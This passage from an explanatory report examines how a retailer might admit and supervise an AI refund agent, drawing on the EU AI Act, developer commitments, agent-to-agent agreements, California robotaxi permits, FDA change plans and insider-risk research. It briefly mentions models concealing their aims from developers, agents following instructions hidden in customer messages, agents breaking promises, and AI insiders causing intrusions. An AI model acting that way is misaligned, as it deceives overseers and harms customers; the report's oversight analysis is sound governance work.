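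The retailer couldn't avoid this by having a manager approve every rejection. Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a summary of the European Commission's draft guidelines, explains that human involvement doesn't change a system's purpose and so doesn't change its classification. The guidelines also treat linked agents as one system if their combined work serves a high-risk purpose, so splitting the sifting between one agent that scores applicants and another that ranks them wouldn't change the classification either.

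After release, the provider must carry out *post-market monitoring*, which means collecting and analysing information about the system's performance for as long as it is in use. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists guidance on this monitoring among the documents the Commission must publish. The European Office of Cyprus's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* describes a planned template that is optional for providers.

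A system must be assessed again after a *substantial modification*, which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. If the retailer let its sifting agent decide on promotions as well, it would have to assess the agent again. A change that the provider specified and assessed in advance does not count, so a company that expects monthly updates has a reason to describe them in the original assessment. The Commission plans guidelines on how to apply this rule.

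The postponement makes it harder to tell whether the Act covers systems already in use. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that high-risk systems in service before the new dates will be covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A sifting agent launched in November 2027 might therefore stay outside the rules for years, or come under them when its model is next replaced. The retailer would need a record of each change to show whether the rules applied.

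The high-risk rules are still a year away. Once they apply, national authorities will be able to order a provider to correct a high-risk system or withdraw it from the market. A deployer will have to suspend its use of a system if it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed. Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which the Commission oversees. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has already questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

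### Audits and promises by developers

Illinois regulates AI developers rather than how AI is used, and requires annual audits of large AI companies. An auditor can find that a company ignores its own safety procedures, which no customer could discover alone. But if a developer updated its model every 30 days, it would release about 12 versions between audits, so the retailer would still have to test the version it received.

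Developers have also made their own commitments. Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since February 2026, provides for periodic Risk Reports, in which the company describes the risks from its models and its measures against them. These reports can track a company's models over time, whereas a system card covers one release. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to make a safety case before they continue frontier training. That would move the decision earlier, to when customers do not yet have access to a model but it can already cause harm inside the company.

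In the same month, Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Evaluators who work inside a company could see failed tests and internal incidents that never appear in a system card. Their value depends on terms that a promise alone does not settle: which systems they may examine, whether they may publish without the company's consent, and what happens if they advise against a release.

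By December 2026, the Risk Reports were part of a policy already in force, but the safety case for training was still a proposal and embedding evaluators was still a pledge. OpenAI resumed training without internet access, which was a real restriction, but outsiders can't tell whether a complete safety case supported that decision.

Even if a developer fully honoured its commitment, that would not cover the refund desk. A developer's safety case concerns the model and the dangers the developer can foresee across all its customers, such as help with a cyberattack. The developer does not know that the retailer caps refunds at 200 dollars, that its employees catch three in four wrongful payments, or that it has just started selling laptops. A mistaken refund of 150 dollars is too small to matter in a case about catastrophic risk, but a hundred of them a day could ruin the retailer's budget.

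The retailer cannot test whether the model would help to build a weapon or would conceal its aims from its developer. It needs the developer's evidence on those questions and its own evidence on refunds. IMDA recommends agreeing terms with suppliers on security, performance and data protection, and narrowing the agent's use if the supplier won't provide enough information. The retailer's contract could also require a minimum notice period before the model changes, a distinct name for each version, and a deadline for reporting incidents.

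### Agents that deal with other organisations

A contract with one supplier is of little use when the refund agent interacts with an agent that someone else controls. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources addresses this in its August 2026 framework, which the Gradient Institute prepared. The framework sorts deployments into three tiers by the minimum shared governance that the interacting agents can rely on.

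| Tier | Who governs the agents | Example for the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Singular | One organisation governs them all | The refund agent asks the retailer's own stock agent whether a coat has come back |
| Federated | Several organisations follow agreed rules | The refund agent claims the cost of a damaged parcel from a courier's agent |
| Open | No central authority | A customer's personal agent demands a refund |

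The retailer can switch off both agents in the first tier but only its own in the second. The Department's main conclusion is that, with each tier, controls depend less on the deployer and more on shared agreements and public infrastructure. Passing every test in the first tier therefore doesn't justify admission to the second.

Problems can arise even between well-behaved agents. IMDA gives the example of a support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly while a revenue-protection agent blocks refunds above a threshold. A manager can settle the conflict if both agents belong to one company, but the retailer and the courier have to agree in advance how to resolve it, and their agreement would need at least four parts.

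*Terms of conduct* would set out what each agent may promise and when a promise binds the agent's owner. Suppose the courier's agent accepts a claim for 150 dollars, the refund agent pays the customer, and the courier then says its agent could accept claims only up to 100 dollars. If the terms include that limit, the retailer's software can reject the promise before anyone pays.

A *persistent identity* would let the retailer know that it is dealing with the same courier's agent as last week. Otherwise, an operator whose agent had cheated could bring it back under a new name. IMDA recommends giving each agent a unique identity that others can verify cryptographically, linking it to an accountable person or department, and recording on whose behalf the agent acts. But if the courier replaces the model behind its agent, the agent may behave differently under the same identity.

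*Records of past conduct* should therefore include the model version and whether the agent kept its promises. They should separate small claims from large ones, so that an agent can't build its reputation on easy work. Each side should keep its own log, because a log that only the courier controls would be poor evidence against it.

A dispute procedure would name a person at each company, require both companies to preserve their logs, and specify who holds the money until the dispute is settled. It should also let either company suspend dealings immediately. The courier's other customers may need a warning, since the same fault could affect them.

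In open environments, the retailer may have no agreement to invoke. For these environments, the Department distinguishes agents whose operators lock down what they can do from general-purpose agents that take part in looser, overlapping forms of governance. The refund desk suits the first kind. It can treat every message from a customer's agent as an unproven claim, send refunds only to the original card, and apply the same cap as for a human customer. MSD, a pharmaceutical company in IMDA's collection of cases, similarly restricts agents built into software it buys, which by default may act only within their own vendor's products.

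The Department's framework is a way of analysing these problems, based on existing research and consultation with industry. The retailer can use it to identify where its own controls end, but the framework includes no results from organisations that adopted such agreements.

### Permits for driverless cars

Other industries have had longer to decide who may admit a system that acts without constant supervision. California requires separate permits for testing a self-driving car with a safety driver, testing it without one, and offering it to the public. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues these permits based largely on the company's own tests and certifications, and companies must report collisions. A separate state commission regulates passenger services.

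An outside authority can restrict a system's use after an accident, as California did with one company's robotaxis in October 2023. On 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. On 24 October, the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and public service but let it keep testing with safety drivers.

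The DMV suspended Cruise's permits because it considered the cars unsafe for the public and found that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. According to its order, the video that Cruise first showed officials ended before the car dragged the woman. Cruise disputed this account. The suspension had no end date, and Cruise had to satisfy the DMV before getting its permits back. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, before Cruise had resumed driverless service in the state.

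Several features would transfer to agents. With separate permits, removing supervision requires a new admission decision even if the system hasn't changed. Cruise went back to a safer stage instead of losing all permission, and the refund agent could similarly go back to proposing payments for staff to approve. The authority did not have to wait for the company to admit a problem, and it treated doubtful candour as a separate reason for suspension. The retailer should likewise give a false report by the agent or its supplier more weight than an ordinary error.

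The permit did not prevent the crash, and the conditions that made the suspension possible are less common with agents. A collision on a city street has witnesses and often a police report, whereas a leaked address may leave no trace visible to outsiders. In several of the 2026 incidents, the affected organisations had noticed nothing. California also deals with a few dozen companies that all want to do roughly the same thing on public roads. Agents pay refunds, write code and order stock in private systems, so one permit could not set useful limits for all of them.

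### Approving changes in advance

A permit works best for a system that stays the same. If a manufacturer expects to update a medical device's software, it can submit a *predetermined change control plan* to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with its application to sell the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described in it without a new application each time, as long as it tests them as agreed. Any other change that would normally need FDA review still does.

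A plan has three parts. The table applies them to the refund agent and to an imagined program that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans.

| Part of the plan | Scan software | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the changes | Retraining on images from new types of scanner | A new version of the same supplier's model, with the same tools and limits |
| Protocol for making and testing them | Training data, tests and pass marks | A replay of 1,500 past large refunds, with at most 70 wrongful payments |
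| Assessment of their effects | How each change, alone or with others, could harm patients | A more persuasive model could make mistakes harder for employees to catch |

The numbers for the refund agent are based on the loss the retailer will tolerate. If the employees' catch rate and the error rate on small refunds stay the same, an error rate of 6% on large refunds would bring the expected loss to exactly 300 dollars a day. If the replayed cases are independent, a model with a true error rate of 6% would pass the test less than 2% of the time, and one with the old model's rate of 4% would pass about 90% of the time.

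A smaller test would not tell them apart. With 300 cases, the retailer could allow only about 10 errors to be equally confident, and a model with a 4% error rate would then fail about two-thirds of the time. The larger test uses 15 days of past large refunds, and auditors must first establish the right decision for each one. The plan would also have to include planted cases to measure the employees' catch rate, because the calculation depends on it.

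The FDA precedent suits AI agents because the deployer must set the pass mark before anyone has seen the new model or promised a launch date. It also resembles the EU's treatment of planned changes. As with the FDA, someone outside the project should approve the plan.

The main difference is that a medical manufacturer controls changes to its own software, while the retailer may learn only that its supplier has released "an improved version". A general-purpose model can also change in ways that the protocol doesn't measure. The new model might pass the refund test but be much more likely to follow instructions hidden in a customer's message. The plan should therefore require every version to pass the attack and privacy tests, and it should not cover new tools. Giving the agent access to email attachments, for example, would need a new admission decision.

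### Vetting staff and then supervising them

Organisations already admit people whose intentions they can't see. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, ask what AI security can learn from *personnel security*, the practice of protecting an organisation from people it trusts. They define an *insider* as someone who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and extend the definition to AI systems.

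*We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a shorter commentary by the same two researchers for the British defence think tank RUSI, divides the protective measures into three groups. *Pre-trust* measures, such as vetting, come before a person gets access, and *in-trust* measures, such as continuous monitoring, come afterwards. *Foundations*, such as governance and risk management, support both.

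Part of the case for continuing supervision is that most known human insiders became harmful after joining their organisation, so even perfect screening before they joined would have missed them. Martin and Mercer see parallels in AI systems that change after exposure to new data, receive malicious instructions, or suffer from *prompt-rot*, in which well-meaning developers gradually alter the prompts. The refund agent could pass its trial without deception and still become unsafe in its second year.

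Access also tends to grow. An employee who moves to a new job often keeps the access rights from the old one, and an agent might accumulate rights the same way. Suppose the retailer lets the refund agent read the full customer database for one week to handle a recall of faulty coats. If nobody removes the permission afterwards, the privacy claim in the safety case becomes false. An expiry date on every temporary right would prevent this, and a monthly comparison of the agent's actual permissions with its operating limits would catch any that people missed.

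Martin and Mercer also borrow four dimensions of trustworthiness in people: benign intentions, integrity, competence and consistency. They think the last three carry over to AI reasonably well. The retailer can measure competence by error rates, consistency by repeated runs, and part of integrity by whether the agent's reports match the payment log. Intentions are harder to apply to an AI system, because its outputs depend on its training and instructions. The retailer can partly avoid the question by limiting what the agent could do, whatever its aims.

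In one respect, agents are easier to vet than people. Martin and Mercer suggest that testers with enough resources might evaluate a language model in a day, because it doesn't get tired. The retailer can give an agent the same temptation 1,000 times with slightly different wording, which no job applicant would tolerate. But an applicant's references describe the person who will turn up for work, whereas an agent's test results describe a model that the supplier may later replace.

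Deterrence carries over poorly from employees to AI agents, because it is unclear how anyone could hold an AI system accountable. The deployer therefore has to name a person who answers for the agent. Martin and Mercer think a removed AI system is less likely than a former employee to keep causing harm. Someone else could still do harm with the agent's passwords, so the retailer should cancel them on the day it retires the agent.

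Personnel security is an unproven model to copy. Martin and Mercer say that many of its practices have little basis in evidence, and their comparison with AI is an argument by analogy. But later evidence supports one of their observations. They wrote in 2025 that few cases of AI insiders had come to light because nobody was actively looking. A year later, Anthropic found intrusions into three organisations within a day of starting to search its test records.

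### Outside approval or the deployer's own decision

The regimes and precedents place the power to admit an agent, and the power to stop it, in different hands.

| Arrangement | Who admits | What reopens the decision | Who can withdraw permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's framework (voluntary) | The deployer | New technology, surroundings, results or laws | The deployer |
| EU rules for high-risk systems (binding from December 2027 or August 2028) | The provider, in some cases with an approved outside body | A substantial modification | The provider, the deployer for its own use, or a national authority |
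| California's permits (binding) | The state | A move to a less supervised stage, or safety concerns | The state |
| FDA change plans (binding once authorised) | The FDA | A change outside the plan that needs review | The FDA or the manufacturer |
| Staff vetting (mostly internal practice) | The employer | A new role or signs of trouble | The employer |

One argument for outside approval is that the people an agent may harm have no say in the decision to admit it. The retailer gains from a faster refund desk, while its customers bear much of the harm if their addresses leak. A company in that position will tend to accept more risk than its customers would. An outside body could also compare many deployers, notice when the same model update was causing problems for all of them, and demand records that a supplier would refuse to show a single shop. Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates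 that rely on an independent body for similar reasons.

But the retailer deploying the agent knows things that a central authority would struggle to learn, such as which refunds its employees find hard to judge. Outside approval might also encourage the retailer to stop looking for problems because an expert had already found the agent safe. And a slow approval process can reduce safety if it delays an update that fixes a dangerous fault.

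The workload is another serious obstacle. If a regulator were responsible for 10,000 business agents, and each changed once a month and needed five working days of review each time, the reviews would take 50,000 working days a month, or about 2,500 full-time reviewers. If the regulator instead approved a change plan for each agent once a year, it would need about 230 reviewers, plus more for changes outside the plans. Even that would be a lot of review for agents that mostly pay small refunds or book meeting rooms.

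Outside approval therefore makes most sense where a failure would cause severe or irreversible harm to people who never agreed to the risk. The EU tries to identify such cases with its list of high-risk areas, but the list is based on an agent's purpose. It would cover an agent that only advises a manager on job applications, but not one that can email thousands of customers' addresses to a stranger. Adding an agent's permissions to the criteria would bring the second agent under review too.

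For most other agents, it is better for the deployer to decide whether to admit the agent and for an authority to have the power to inspect it, demand incident reports and suspend it. The retailer would admit its own refund agent under a cap it can justify. If it hid a leak, it would face an order like the one that stopped Cruise's driverless cars.
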